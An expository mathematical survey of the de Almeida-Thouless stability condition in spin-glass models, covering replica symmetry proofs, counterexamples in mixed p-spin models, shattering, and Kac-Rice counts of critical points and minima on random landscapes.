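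The case $A\le1$ is harder because one must rule out every other distribution. Jagannath and Tobasco did this for $\beta\le3/2$, for all sufficiently large $\beta$, and for all sufficiently strong fields, leaving a bounded region of temperatures and fields open. *The replica symmetric region in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick mean field spin glass model* had earlier presented an argument that replica symmetry extends to the AT line, but Brennecke and Schertzer (2024) wrote in *On the Replica Symmetry of a Variant of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Spin Glass* that a complete proof was still missing. Lopatto supplied one in 2026, with help from large language models, by checking $G$ separately on the two sides of $q$.

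For $t<q$ it is enough to show that $\Gamma(t)\ge t$. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a function of a Gaussian variable by the variance of that variable times the mean squared slope of the function. The slope of $\tanh$ is $\operatorname{sech}^2$, and given $X_t$, the field $X_q$ is Gaussian with variance $\beta^2(q-t)$. So

$$q-\Gamma(t)=\mathbb{E}\operatorname{Var}\big(\tanh X_q\,\big|\,X_t\big)\le\beta^2(q-t)\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4X_q=A\,(q-t),$$

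and hence $\Gamma(t)-t\ge(1-A)(q-t)\ge0$. On this side the local condition already implies the global one.

For $t>q$ the goal is $\Gamma(t)\le t$. Let $m_t=\tanh X_t$. The drift of $X_t$ cancels in the equation for $m_t$, which leaves

$$dm_t=\beta(1-m_t^2)\,dW_t,\qquad \Gamma'(t)=\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}(1-m_t^2)^2,$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion. At $t=q$ the slope $\Gamma'$ equals $A$. If it never exceeds 1 after that, $\Gamma$ stays below the diagonal.

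The earlier bound $\beta\le3/2$ comes from the same slope, which is $\beta^2f(t)$ with $f(t)=\mathbb{E}(1-m_t^2)^2=\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4X_t$. Jagannath and Tobasco show that $f'\le2\beta^2(2f-3f^{3/2})$, so $f$ can grow only while it is below $4/9$. The slope therefore never exceeds the larger of $A$ and $\frac49\beta^2$, and both are at most 1 if $A\le1$ and $\beta\le3/2$.

Lopatto's proof instead distinguishes cases by the size of $\beta^2(1-q)$. If it is at most 1, the inequality $(1-m_t^2)^2\le1-m_t^2$ gives

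$$\Gamma'(t)\le\beta^2\big(1-\Gamma(t)\big)\le\beta^2(1-q)\le1 .$$

Brennecke and Yau had already covered this region by another method. At low temperature the region falls well short of the AT line. Nearly all the contributions to $\beta^2(1-q)$ then come from spins in a field close to zero, as in the low-temperature formula for $A$, so $\beta^2(1-q)$ is about $\frac32A$ and the region ends near $A=\frac23$.

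If $\beta^2(1-q)>1$, Lopatto first shows that $h<\beta^2q$, so the uniform field is weak compared with the variance of the random one. Conditional on its value at $q$, the later field is an ordinary Gaussian variable reweighted by $\cosh$. This turns $f(t)$ into an integral of two even functions. One is $\operatorname{sech}^3x$ after Gaussian smoothing, and the other is proportional to

$$e^{-x^2/(2\beta^2q)}\,\frac{\cosh\big(hx/(\beta^2q)\big)}{\cosh x}.$$

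Because $h<\beta^2q$, the second function decreases as $x$ moves away from zero, as does $\operatorname{sech}^3x$. Both functions are largest in the same place, and smoothing one of them can only lower the integral of their product. With the normalising factor of the reweighting, this gives

$$\Gamma'(t)\le A\,e^{-\beta^2(t-q)/2}\le1 .$$

The proof needs the bound on $h$ only because a uniform field shifts the distribution of $X_q$ to one side. If the external field is random, Gaussian and centred at zero, the corresponding function decreases without such a bound. *On the Almeida-Thouless transition line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2021) treats this random-field model, for which the AT condition had been found to be exact some years earlier.

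The inequalities are strict away from $q$, even on the AT line itself ($A=1$), so the new overlaps that appear just beyond the line must be close to $q$. *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (Lopatto, 2026) shows that everywhere on the unstable side, where $A>1$ and $h>0$, the overlaps fill an interval from $q_-$ to $q_+$, with a smooth positive density inside it and positive probability at both endpoints. The SK model thus goes directly from a single overlap to full RSB. The largest overlap, $q_+$, occurs for more than three eighths of all replica pairs.

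These statements concern the limit $N\to\infty$. Kusuoka and Nakajima obtained finite-size bounds for $A<1$ in a positive field, without using Parisi's formula. The mean square of $R_{12}-q$ is at most a constant divided by $N$, and the average of $\frac1N\log Z$ lies below $\phi_{\rm RS}$ by at most another constant divided by $N$. The constants can be chosen uniformly on any closed, bounded set of temperatures and positive fields with $A<1$.

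The proof takes two replicas with the same couplings and adds a reward $\frac{uN}{2}(R_{12}-q)^2$ for overlaps different from $q$. A small enough reward leaves the limiting free energy unchanged, which would be impossible if overlaps at a fixed distance from $q$ had more than an exponentially small probability. Estimating the effect of adding one spin then shows that the fluctuations are of order $1/\sqrt N$.

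The spin-glass susceptibility, whose formula they also prove, measures the fluctuations in the replicon direction. With $D_{ab}=R_{ab}-q$, its average over the couplings is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\chi_{\rm SG}=N\,\mathbb{E}\big\langle D_{12}^2-2D_{12}D_{13}+D_{12}D_{34}\big\rangle .$$

The weights $1,-2,1$ for pairs with two, one and no replicas in common are the coefficients in the eigenvalue $P-2Q+R$. Kusuoka and Nakajima formalised their main results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The scaling changes at $\beta=1$ without a field, where the AT line begins. Kusuoka and Nakajima report that Du and Huang found overlap fluctuations of order $N^{-1/3}$ there, much larger than $N^{-1/2}$.

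### Mixed models: a better solution out of sight

A mixed p-spin model has the same $\pm1$ spins, but its energy can also contain products of three or more spins with random Gaussian coefficients. A function $\xi_0$ describes the mixture: the energies of two configurations with overlap $r$ have covariance $N\xi_0(r)$. Products of $p$ spins contribute a term in $r^p$, and the SK model has $\xi_0(r)=r^2/2$. With $\xi=\beta^2\xi_0$, the RS equation and the AT quantity become

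$$q=\mathbb{E}\tanh^2\big(\sqrt{\xi'(q)}\,Z+h\big),\qquad A=\xi''(q)\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4\big(\sqrt{\xi'(q)}\,Z+h\big).$$

Half of the SK result holds for all these models. Jagannath and Tobasco prove that replica symmetry implies $A\le1$, so $A>1$ rules it out. The RS equation can now have several solutions, in which case $A$ must exceed 1 at every one of them to rule out replica symmetry. But $A<1$ does not guarantee replica symmetry. Jagannath and Tobasco had conjectured that it would, though they had doubts about models with no $r^2$ term. They did prove that in any field above a fixed positive strength, the condition is exact at low enough temperatures.

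Failures can come only from overlaps larger than $q$, because the argument for $t<q$ carries over to every mixed model. To the right of $q$, the slope of the curve is

$$\Gamma'(t)=\xi''(t)\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4X_t .$$

In the SK model, $\xi''$ is the constant $\beta^2$. With products of three or more spins, $\xi''$ grows with $t$, and the slope can start below 1 and climb well above it. $A$ is the slope only at $t=q$.

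Mourrat and Schertzer (2026), in *On the local nature of the de Almeida-Thouless line*, turned this into a counterexample. They take

$$\xi_0(r)=\frac{r^2}{2}+\frac{(Cr)^p}{p},\qquad p\ge3,\quad h=0,$$

which is the SK model plus a $p$-spin interaction whose strength $C$ one can choose. At $q=0$ the extra term has no second derivative, so $A=\beta^2$ for every $C$. Yet for any $\beta<1$, a large enough $C$ breaks replica symmetry.

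Mourrat and Schertzer prove this with an upper bound on the free energy, but the entropy gives a quicker check. In zero field the overlap 0 always occurs, so replica symmetry can only mean $q=0$. The RS free energy is then $\log2+\frac12\beta^2\xi_0(1)$, and the entropy per spin is

$$\log2-\tfrac12\beta^2\xi_0(1).$$

For $p=3$, $C=2.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, $\xi_0(1)$ is about $5.71$ and the entropy is about $-0.02$, which is impossible for discrete spins. But $A$ is only $0.25$, and it does not depend on the rise of $\xi''(t)$ from $0.25$ at $t=0$ to about $8$ at $t=1$. Unlike in the SK model, the entropy here is negative while the replicon eigenvalue is still positive, at $0.75$.

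The replicon test can fail even at the minimiser of the RS free energy, so choosing the wrong solution of the RS equation does not explain the failure. Mourrat and Schertzer show this by choosing $C$ so large that replica symmetry ends at some $\beta_c<1$ and then looking just beyond $\beta_c$. By continuity, $q=0$ is still the only minimiser there, and $A$ is still below 1.

Brennecke and Schertzer had found a similar failure in a variant of the SK model proposed by Erwin Bolthausen. Its spins have a prescribed mean $m$ before the interaction acts, and only their deviations from $m$ interact. The analogue of the AT condition is $\beta^2(1-m^2)^2\le1$. But $N$ spins with mean $m$ have only about $e^{I(m)N}$ typical configurations, where $I(m)$ is the entropy of one such spin, and the simple formula for the free energy fails once $\beta^2(1-m^2)^2>4I(m)$. For $|m|$ above about $0.86$, $4I(m)<1$,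 so the formula can fail while the AT-type condition still holds. A strong bias leaves too few configurations to reach the low energies the formula requires.

Proving replica symmetry in a mixed model therefore requires checking $\Gamma$ on the whole interval from $q$ to 1. The calculation involves only one variable, and sometimes a crude bound is enough. Jagannath and Tobasco show that $\xi''(1)\le1$ guarantees replica symmetry in any field, because the slope of $\Gamma$ then never exceeds 1.

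### The jump in pure p-spin models

The local test fails most completely in a pure p-spin model in zero field, where $\xi(r)=\beta^2r^p$ with $p\ge3$. The solution $q=0$ exists at every temperature, and $\xi''(0)=0$, so $A=0$ and the replicon eigenvalue is 1, its largest possible value, for all $\beta$.

Replica symmetry still ends at a positive temperature. *On the Gardner Transition in the Ising Pure p-Spin Glass* (Zhou, 2024) proves that it holds exactly for $\beta\le\beta_1$, and locates $\beta_1$ between $1.05$ and $1.1$ for $p=3$. The RS entropy is still about $0.09$ per spin at $\beta=1.1$, so its sign does not reveal the transition either.

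Near $t=0$, the curve $\Gamma(t)$ is proportional to $t^{p-1}$, so it starts out flat and below the diagonal. At high temperature it stays below. On cooling, its middle part rises above the diagonal, so the curve crosses the diagonal twice. The left crossing is a local maximum of $G$, and the right crossing is a new local minimum. This minimum is as low as $G(0)$ at $\beta_1$ and lower beyond it. For $p=3$ and $\beta=1.05$, the minimum is already at an overlap of about $0.74$. For $p=20$ and $\beta=1.15$, it is within a millionth of 1.

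Just beyond $\beta_1$ the solution has one step of RSB, with overlaps 0 and $q_1$. The overlap $q_1$ is already large when it appears, but the fraction of pairs that have it grows from zero. The overlap distribution therefore changes continuously, although the set of overlap values jumps. In the SK model the corresponding curve is concave, so if it leaves $q=0$ below the diagonal it stays below, and no such jump is possible.

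A replicon-type condition becomes useful again at lower temperatures. Elizabeth Gardner had predicted a second transition in these models, from one-step to full RSB. Zhou (2026), in *On the Gardner Transition in the Ising Pure p-Spin Glass II*, proves that it occurs at a unique $\beta_2>\beta_1$, with long appendix proofs that language models drafted. If $m$ is the fraction of pairs with overlap 0, the transition occurs where

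$$\xi''(q_1)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\cosh^m(Y)\operatorname{sech}^4(Y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\cosh^m(Y)}=1,\qquad Y=\sqrt{\xi'(q_1)}\,Z .$$

The left-hand side is the AT quantity at the overlap $q_1$, except that the average is now weighted by $\cosh^m$. Beyond $\beta_2$, the single value $q_1$ spreads into an interval, while the overlap 0 remains isolated. So for these models the local calculation locates the transition out of the one-step phase but not the transition into it.

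### Clusters before the transition

The spherical version of the model shows the difference between the tests in elementary functions. Its spins are real numbers with $\sum_i\sigma_i^2=N$, and in zero field it is replica symmetric exactly when

$$\beta^2t^p+\log(1-t)+t\le0\qquad\text{for all }0\le t<1,$$

a criterion that Kim (2026), in *Non-Shattering at and Above the Dynamical Temperature*, uses. The left-hand side plays the role of $G(0)-G(t)$. Near $t=0$ it is approximately $\beta^2t^p-\frac12t^2$. For $p=2$ the sign depends on whether $\beta^2$ exceeds $\frac12$, and since $\log(1-t)+t\le-\frac12t^2$, the local test is again exact. For $p\ge3$ the expression is negative near zero at every positive temperature, and only larger values of $t$ can violate the criterion.

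For $p=3$ the left-hand side decreases steadily in $t$ at high temperature. At $T=\sqrt3/2\approx0.866$ it develops a flat point at $t=\frac12$, which splits into a local maximum and a local minimum at lower temperatures. The maximum reaches zero at $T\approx0.829$, at an overlap of about $0.64$, and replica symmetry fails below that temperature. Between the two temperatures the RS solution is exact and locally stable, but $G$ has a second minimum that is still too high to affect the free energy. Physicists call the higher temperature the dynamical transition and the lower one the static transition.

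In this intermediate range, the Gibbs measure is expected to shatter into exponentially many small, well-separated clusters, each with an exponentially small share of the probability. El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke (2023), in *Shattering in Pure Spherical Spin Glasses*, proved this for large $p$ in part of the range. Ben Arous and Jagannath (2021), in *Shattering Versus Metastability in Spin Glasses*, proved a somewhat weaker form of shattering just above the static transition. They also found that metastable states, in which a system can remain for a very long time, exist up to a temperature expected to be higher than the dynamical transition. Kim shows that, under their definition, shattering does not occur for $p=3$ at or above $T=\sqrt3/2$.

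With $\pm1$ spins the gap can be much wider. For large $p$, *Near-optimal shattering in the Ising pure p-spin* (2024) proves shattering for all $\beta$ between $\sqrt{2\log p/p}$ and $\sqrt{2\log2}$. The lower limit tends to zero as $p$ grows, so the clusters can form at temperatures far above where replica symmetry fails.

Shattering is compatible with replica symmetry because two independent replicas almost never fall in the same cluster, so their overlap is still 0, as the RS solution requires. But the clusters matter for an algorithm that moves in small steps. El Alaoui and colleagues consider Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise) started from a typical configuration of the Gibbs measure. In the shattered phase, it stays close to its starting point for a time exponential in $N$, even though $A=0$.

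## What the condition says about the number and structure of minima

For Gaussian energies on a sphere, the stability condition and the expected number of minima can both be calculated in closed form, and they give the same threshold. The landscape has one minimum where $A<1$, and the expected number of minima is exponential in the dimension where $A>1$. This agreement is not obvious, because De Almeida and Thouless derived their condition for the Gibbs measure at positive temperature. At zero temperature it becomes a condition on the bottom of the landscape, which might have little to do with the number of minima.

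### The Kac-Rice formula

To count the critical points of a smooth function $f$ of one variable, look at where $f'$ lies within a small window of width $\varepsilon$ around zero. Near each critical point this happens on an interval of length about $\varepsilon/|f''|$. Integrating $|f''|/\varepsilon$ over these intervals therefore adds 1 for each critical point. For a random energy $E$ on a higher-dimensional surface, the determinant of the Hessian $K$ replaces $f''$, and averaging over the disorder gives the Kac-Rice formula for the number $\mathcal N$ of critical points:

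$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal N=\int p_\sigma(0)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|\det K(\sigma)|\;\Big|\;\nabla E(\sigma)=0\Big]\,d\sigma .$$

Here $p_\sigma(0)$ is the probability density of a zero gradient at $\sigma$. Fyodorov (2013), in *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory*, points out that without the absolute value, each critical point counts as $+1$ or $-1$, and the total depends only on the topology of the surface. To count minima alone, one includes only Hessians whose eigenvalues are all positive.

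The formula also applies to training losses, as in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) and *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026).

The result is an average of the count itself, which physicists call an annealed average, and it can be far larger than the count in a typical draw. Suppose a fraction $e^{-0.1N}$ of all draws have $e^{0.3N}$ critical points and the others have two. The average is then about $e^{0.2N}$, although almost every draw has two. However, by Markov's inequality, the count almost never exceeds its average by an exponential factor. A small annealed count therefore proves that a landscape is simple, but a large one by itself doesn't prove that it is complex.

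### The replica side of the spherical example

The configurations satisfy $\sum_i\sigma_i^2=N$, and the energy is Gaussian with covariance $N\xi(x)$ at overlap $x$. In this section $\xi$ does not include the factor $\beta^2$. Adding a random field $-\sum_i h_i\sigma_i$, with independent Gaussian $h_i$ of variance $h^2$, changes the covariance to $N(\xi(x)+h^2x)$.

The replica calculation is shorter than for $\pm1$ spins. The average of $Z^r$ is an integral of $e^{N\Phi(Q)}$ over overlap matrices with ones on the diagonal, where

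$$\Phi(Q)=\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a,b}\big(\xi(Q_{ab})+h^2Q_{ab}\big)+\frac12\log\det Q .$$

The determinant measures how much room the sphere has for replicas with these overlaps. Setting all off-diagonal entries to $q$ and letting $r\to0$ gives the RS equation

$$\beta^2\big(\xi'(q)+h^2\big)=\frac{q}{(1-q)^2}.$$

A replicon change $\eta$, whose entries at each replica add up to zero, changes $\Phi$ to second order by

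$$-\frac14\Big(\frac1{(1-q)^2}-\beta^2\xi''(q)\Big)\sum_{a,b}\eta_{ab}^2 .$$

The RS solution is therefore stable when $A=\beta^2(1-q)^2\xi''(q)$ is below 1. This is the same structure as in the SK model, where $\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4$ took the place of $(1-q)^2$. The RS equation now eliminates the temperature, which leaves $A=q\,\xi''(q)/(\xi'(q)+h^2)$. In a positive field $q$ tends to 1 as the temperature goes to zero, so

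$$A=\frac{\xi''(1)}{\xi'(1)+h^2}.$$

The pure $p$-spin model has $\xi(x)=x^p$, which gives $A=p(p-1)/(p+h^2)$, so $A<1$ when $h^2>p(p-2)$. This threshold on $h^2$ is 0 for $p=2$, 3 for $p=3$ and 8 for $p=4$.

The local test is exact here, although it failed badly for pure $p$-spin models without a field. Those failures came from overlaps larger than $q$, which cannot occur at zero temperature because $q=1$. Belius, Černý and colleagues note in *Triviality of the geometry of mixed p-spin spherical Hamiltonians with external field* (2021) that Chen and Sen had already found the same threshold from the zero-temperature Parisi formula.

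### Counting critical points on the sphere

The Kac-Rice calculation uses no replicas. It requires the joint distribution of the gradient and the Hessian at a single point, since by symmetry this distribution is the same at every point on the sphere.

The $N-1$ components of the gradient along the sphere are independent Gaussians with variance $\xi'(1)+h^2$. Multiplying their joint density at zero by the area of the sphere gives $\big(e/(\xi'(1)+h^2)\big)^{N/2}$ to leading exponential order.

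The Hessian is a random matrix plus a shift, $K=W+s\,I$, and is independent of the gradient. The symmetric matrix $W$ has Gaussian entries, with variance $\xi''(1)/N$ off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution between $-2\sqrt{\xi''(1)}$ and $2\sqrt{\xi''(1)}$. The shift $s$ comes from the curvature of the sphere and equals minus the radial slope $\sigma\cdot\nabla E/N$. It is independent of $W$ and Gaussian with mean zero and variance $(\xi'(1)+h^2+\xi''(1))/N$.

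Finally, $|\det K|$ is the exponential of the sum of $\log|\lambda|$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $K$. For a shift within the semicircle, the average of $\log|\lambda|$ is $\frac12\log\xi''(1)+s^2/(4\xi''(1))-\frac12$. Putting the three pieces together, the expected number of critical points with shift $s$ grows like $e^{N\Sigma(s)}$, where

$$\Sigma(s)=\frac12\log A-\frac{s^2}{4\,\xi''(1)}\cdot\frac{A-1}{A+1}\qquad\text{for }|s|\le2\sqrt{\xi''(1)} ,$$

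with the same $A$ as before.

If $A>1$, the rate is largest at $s=0$, where half the eigenvalues of the Hessian are negative, so most critical points are saddles with about $N/2$ escape directions. The complexity of all critical points is $\frac12\log A$, which equals $\frac12\log(p-1)$ for the pure $p$-spin model without a field. For $p=3$, the expected number of critical points therefore grows like $2^{N/2}$, which is about $10^{15}$ at $N=100$.

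If $A<1$, the second term changes sign and the rate rises towards the edges of the semicircle. Its maximum lies outside them, at

$$s=\pm\Big(\sqrt{\xi'(1)+h^2}+\frac{\xi''(1)}{\sqrt{\xi'(1)+h^2}}\Big),$$

and the rate there is exactly zero. All the eigenvalues of $K$ have the same sign at these two shifts, so the points are minima or maxima. Fyodorov kept track of the factors that the exponential rate ignores and found that the expected number tends to 2 for the pure models, and Belius and colleagues proved this for general $\xi$. Every smooth function on a sphere has at least one minimum and one maximum, so an average of 2 leaves no room for further critical points. With probability tending to 1, there are exactly two.

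The number of minima changes at the same place. A minimum needs $s\ge2\sqrt{\xi''(1)}$, or part of the bulk would lie below zero. For $A>1$ the rate falls as $s$ grows, so most minima sit right at this edge, and their complexity is

$$\frac12\log A-\frac{A-1}{A+1}.$$

The exponential growth rate for minima is positive for every $A>1$, but only about $(A-1)^3/24$ when $A$ is just above 1. For $p=3$ without a field, the rate is about $0.013$, compared with $0.347$ for all critical points. At $N=1000$, ignoring prefactors, these rates give about half a million minima among $10^{150}$ critical points.

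A similar match holds for a particle in a random potential with a smooth confining force. Fyodorov and Williams, in *Replica Symmetry Breaking Condition Exposed by Random Matrix Calculation of Landscape Complexity*, show that the zero-temperature RS solution becomes unstable exactly when the expected numbers of stationary points and minima become exponentially large. Here too, the complexity of minima grows as the cube of the distance from the threshold.

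### The case p = 2

For $p=2$ the threshold field is zero, and one can see directly how the critical points disappear. The energy without a field is a quadratic form, whose critical points on the sphere are the $N$ eigenvectors of its matrix, each with two signs. There are $2N$ of them, and $A$ is exactly 1. With a field, critical points correspond to solutions $t$ of

$$\sum_{j=1}^N\frac{w_j}{(t-\lambda_j)^2}=N ,$$

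where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues and $w_j$ the squared components of the field along the eigenvectors. The eigenvalues are about $1/N$ apart, so for $t$ among them the left-hand side is of order $N^2h^2$. This is much too large unless $h$ is tiny. Only two solutions remain, one on each side of the spectrum.

Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2013), in *Topology trivialization and large deviations for the minimum in the simplest random optimization*, trace how critical points disappear as the field $h$ grows. Fields of order $N^{-1/2}$ reduce the number of critical points but leave it proportional to $N$. At $h\sim N^{-1/6}$ only a few critical points remain, and the higher of the two minima begins to turn into a saddle.

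### Annealed and typical counts in the example

Comparing a fixed field with a random one gives a first indication of how misleading the average is on the complicated side. Belius and colleagues find the same threshold for a fixed field but a lower complexity. With $p=3$ and $h^2=1$, the rate is $\frac12\log2-\frac16\approx0.180$ for a fixed field and $\frac12\log\frac32\approx0.203$ for a random field of the same strength.

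The difference comes entirely from rare draws of the field. A fraction of about $e^{-0.019N}$ of the draws have a mean square near $0.75$, and the expected count for such a field is about $e^{0.222N}$, so these draws dominate the average. A typical field has a mean square very close to 1, and its direction does not matter, so the typical count is at most about $e^{0.180N}$. Belius and colleagues also cite a non-rigorous replica calculation for a fixed field, in which the typical count is even smaller but remains exponential everywhere below the threshold.

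For the pure models without a field, the average number of critical points is a much more reliable guide to the actual number. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2026) reviews a proof that, for every $p\ge3$, the ratio of the actual number to the average tends to 1 in a range of energies just above the minimum. For $p=3$, this range runs from the lowest energy, about $-1.657$ per spin, to about $-1.633$.

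*Strong Topological Trivialization of Multi-Species Spherical Spin Glasses* (Sellke and Huang, 2023) studies products of several spheres, with a single sphere as a special case, and assumes that the energy includes linear, quadratic and cubic terms. It shows that on the complicated side of the annealed threshold, typical landscapes have exponentially many well-separated points where the gradient is nearly zero. The threshold therefore marks a real change in typical landscapes, even though the annealed count may be wrong beyond it.

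Proofs for the simple side show that the minimum is unique and that every point with a small gradient lies close to a true critical point, so there are no plateaus far from the minimum where descent could stall. Langevin dynamics at low temperature soon reaches the neighbourhood of the global minimum from any start, and its mixing time grows only like $\log N$.

### Why the two thresholds coincide

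The Hessian at the minimum connects the two calculations. At low temperature the Gibbs measure around a minimum is approximately Gaussian with covariance $TK^{-1}$. The overlap of two replicas near that minimum therefore falls short of 1 by $Tg$, where $g=\frac1N\operatorname{Tr}K^{-1}$ is the average inverse curvature. Substituting $1-q=Tg$ into the AT quantity gives

$$A=\xi''(1)\,g^2 .$$

Now perturb the landscape by a small independent random field of variance $\varepsilon^2$ on each spin. The minimum moves by $K^{-1}$ times the perturbation, which is a mean square of $\varepsilon^2\,\frac1N\operatorname{Tr}K^{-2}$ per spin. For a shifted semicircle,

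$$\frac1N\operatorname{Tr}K^{-2}=\frac{g^2}{1-\xi''(1)g^2}.$$

This is the zero-temperature version of the formula for the spin-glass susceptibility, with the same denominator $1-A$. It diverges exactly when the lower edge of the semicircle reaches zero. On the stable side $g=1/\sqrt{\xi'(1)+h^2}$, and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to

$$\lambda_{\min}=\sqrt{\xi'(1)+h^2}\,\big(1-\sqrt A\big)^2 .$$

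The single minimum therefore becomes flat before the landscape develops many minima. Because the gap is quadratic in $1-\sqrt A$, the minimum is already quite flat well before the threshold. For $p=3$ and $h^2=4$, a third above the threshold, $A$ is $0.86$. The landscape still has a single minimum, but the eigenvalues of the Hessian there range from about $0.015$ to $9.8$.

### Minima on the unstable side

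The form of replica symmetry breaking (RSB) determines what replaces the single minimum. Under one-step RSB, there are a few lowest minima that are far apart, each with a clear gap in its Hessian spectrum. Under full RSB, the lowest configurations form a hierarchy and the gap is zero.

The pure $p$-spin model without a field is the standard example of one-step replica symmetry breaking. Subag's review describes its lowest minima for $p\ge3$ as nearly orthogonal, apart from mirror images when $p$ is even. At low temperature, the Gibbs measure concentrates on thin bands around a small number of these minima. Their energies are proportional to $N$, but the differences between them do not grow with $N$. Two searches could therefore reach nearly the same energy at configurations with overlap near 0.

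For $p=3$, the smallest eigenvalue at the lowest minimum is about $0.07$, and $\xi''(1)g^2$ is about $0.71$. The RS solution at zero temperature in a vanishing field has $A=2$. It is therefore unstable because it assumes that all replicas share one minimum, even though each of the lowest minima is stable by itself.

Under full RSB, some of the near-lowest configurations lie very close together. The nested groups of replicas form a tree because their overlaps are ultrametric, meaning that among any three replicas, the two smallest overlaps are equal. Moving between the closest configurations takes very little energy, which suggests that the landscape is almost flat in some directions. The infinite susceptibility that Thouless and colleagues found throughout Parisi's phase also suggests this, since in the spherical formula an infinite susceptibility requires a Hessian bulk that reaches zero.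 A minimum whose Hessian bulk reaches zero is called marginal.

Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2018), in *Hessian spectrum at the global minimum of high-dimensional random landscapes*, test this picture with a replica calculation. Their energy is a parabola plus a random potential,

$$E(u)=\frac\mu2\|u\|^2+V(u),$$

where the covariance of $V$ at two points is $N\,B(x)$ and $x$ is their squared distance divided by $2N$. The replica-symmetric phase is $\mu>\mu_c=\sqrt{B''(0)}$, which in the present notation is $A=(\mu_c/\mu)^2<1$. The Hessian at the global minimum has a semicircular spectrum in every phase. Its lower edge is $(\mu-\mu_c)^2/\mu$ on the stable side, which equals $\mu(1-\sqrt A)^2$ and so has the same form as on the sphere. Below $\mu_c$, the result depends on how $B$ behaves at large distances.

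| Correlations of the potential | Type of RSB for $\mu<\mu_c$ | Gap at the global minimum |
|---|---|---|
| decay with distance | one-step | positive, of order $(\mu_c-\mu)^4$ near $\mu_c$ |
| grow logarithmically | one-step | zero |
| grow as a power of distance | full | zero |

The fourth power makes the one-step gap so small near the transition that, in practice, such a minimum would be difficult to distinguish from a marginal one. For $B(x)=e^{-x}$, the critical curvature is $\mu_c=1$. The gap is about $0.009$ at $\mu=1.1$, while its leading term is only $7\times10^{-7}$ at $\mu=0.9$. The logarithmic case shows that a zero gap does not always imply full RSB. *Manifolds pinned by a high-dimensional random landscape* (2019) extends the calculation from a single particle to elastic lines and surfaces, and again finds a gap throughout the RS phase. Below the transition, the spectrum is gapped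 under one-step RSB and gapless under full RSB, though some marginal cases share features of both.

These results describe the global minimum, and minima at higher energies can differ from it. In the pure $p$-spin model, the lowest minima have a gap, but most minima lie at $s=2\sqrt{\xi''(1)}$, where the bulk touches zero, so they are marginal. For $p=3$, the energy of these marginal minima is the $-1.633$ mentioned above, which physicists call the threshold energy. Above it, typical critical points are saddles.

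Kent-Dobias explains in *Conditioning the complexity of random landscapes on marginal optima* why marginal minima matter for algorithms. Later work found that, depending on the starting point and the dynamics, descent can end above or below the threshold energy, where physicists had long expected it to stop. The minima it reaches are still marginal, even at energies where stiffer minima or saddles greatly outnumber them.

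### Counting local minima in the SK model

In 1980 Alan Bray and Michael Moore found that the number of local minima in the SK model grows like $e^{0.199N}$, where $N$ is the number of spins. A local minimum here is a configuration in which no single spin flip lowers the energy.

For a fixed configuration, let $x_i=\sigma_i\sum_jJ_{ij}\sigma_j$. Flipping spin $i$ raises the energy exactly when $x_i>0$, so a local minimum requires all $N$ values to be positive. Each has variance close to 1. If they were independent, all would be positive with probability $2^{-N}$, and the $2^N$ configurations would contain one local minimum on average. But $x_i$ and $x_j$ both contain the coupling $J_{ij}$, which gives them a covariance of $1/N$.

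That small correlation has a large effect. One can write $x_i=z_i+u$, where the $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussians and $u$ is a common Gaussian term with variance $1/N$. A value $u$ of order 1 has probability about $e^{-Nu^2/2}$, and all the $x_i$ are then positive with probability $F(u)^N$, where $F$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The expected number therefore grows at the rate

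$$\max_u\Big[\log2+\log F(u)-\frac{u^2}2\Big]\approx0.199 ,$$

with the maximum at $u\approx0.506$. For 100 spins this is about 450 million local minima among $10^{30}$ configurations.

The same calculation gives the energy of these states. Under the condition that all $x_i$ are positive, their average at the maximum is $2u$, and the energy per spin is $-u$, or about $-0.506$. The true minimum is $-0.763$. Nearly all the states in Bray and Moore's count therefore have much higher energy than the configurations that dominate the Gibbs measure at low temperature.

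A uniform physical field $B$ replaces $2F(u)$ by $F(u+B)+F(u-B)$. This sum equals 1 at $u=0$ and increases with $u$, so the growth rate is positive for every $B$, though it is only about $e^{-B^2}/\pi$ for strong fields. The expected number of local minima therefore grows exponentially with system size in any finite field. This agrees with the AT line, where the critical field diverges as the temperature goes to zero.

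### Minima that the test cannot detect

$A<1$ does not imply a single minimum, except in special cases like the sphere with a random or uniform field. The AT quantity describes only replicas at the bottom of the landscape, not minima far above it.

A small change to the 3-spin energy shows this. Choose a fixed direction, let $m$ be the overlap of $\sigma$ with it, and add $-2Nm^3$ to the random energy without any field. Among configurations with overlap $m$, the RS value of the lowest energy per spin is

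$$-2m^3-\sqrt{3(1-m^2)} ,$$

and the AT quantity is $2(1-m^2)$. The energy is lowest at $m\approx0.95$, where it is about $-2.26$ and $A$ is about $0.18$. The bottom of this landscape is replica symmetric by a wide margin.

But the minima of the original 3-spin energy are still there. A typical one has an overlap $m$ of order $1/\sqrt N$ with the chosen direction, and the new term changes the slope and curvature at such a point by amounts that vanish for large $N$. A minimum with a gap in its Hessian therefore moves only slightly. Exponentially many minima remain at energies between about $-1.66$ and $-1.63$, and descent from a random starting point begins with $m$ close to zero, where these minima lie.

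Replica symmetry breaking can also occur without exponentially many minima. Fyodorov and Williams report this for a particle confined by hard walls instead of a smooth force, though there are still exponentially many stationary points whenever replica symmetry is broken.

Maillard and colleagues note that there is now substantial evidence that optimisation can work well in learning problems even when suboptimal minima exist.

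## The condition for a model trained on random data

In the SK model, the AT quantity measures how a small disturbance spreads from spin to spin. In a trained model, the disturbance spreads from training examples to parameters and back, so the calculation starts with how a fitted model responds to one example.

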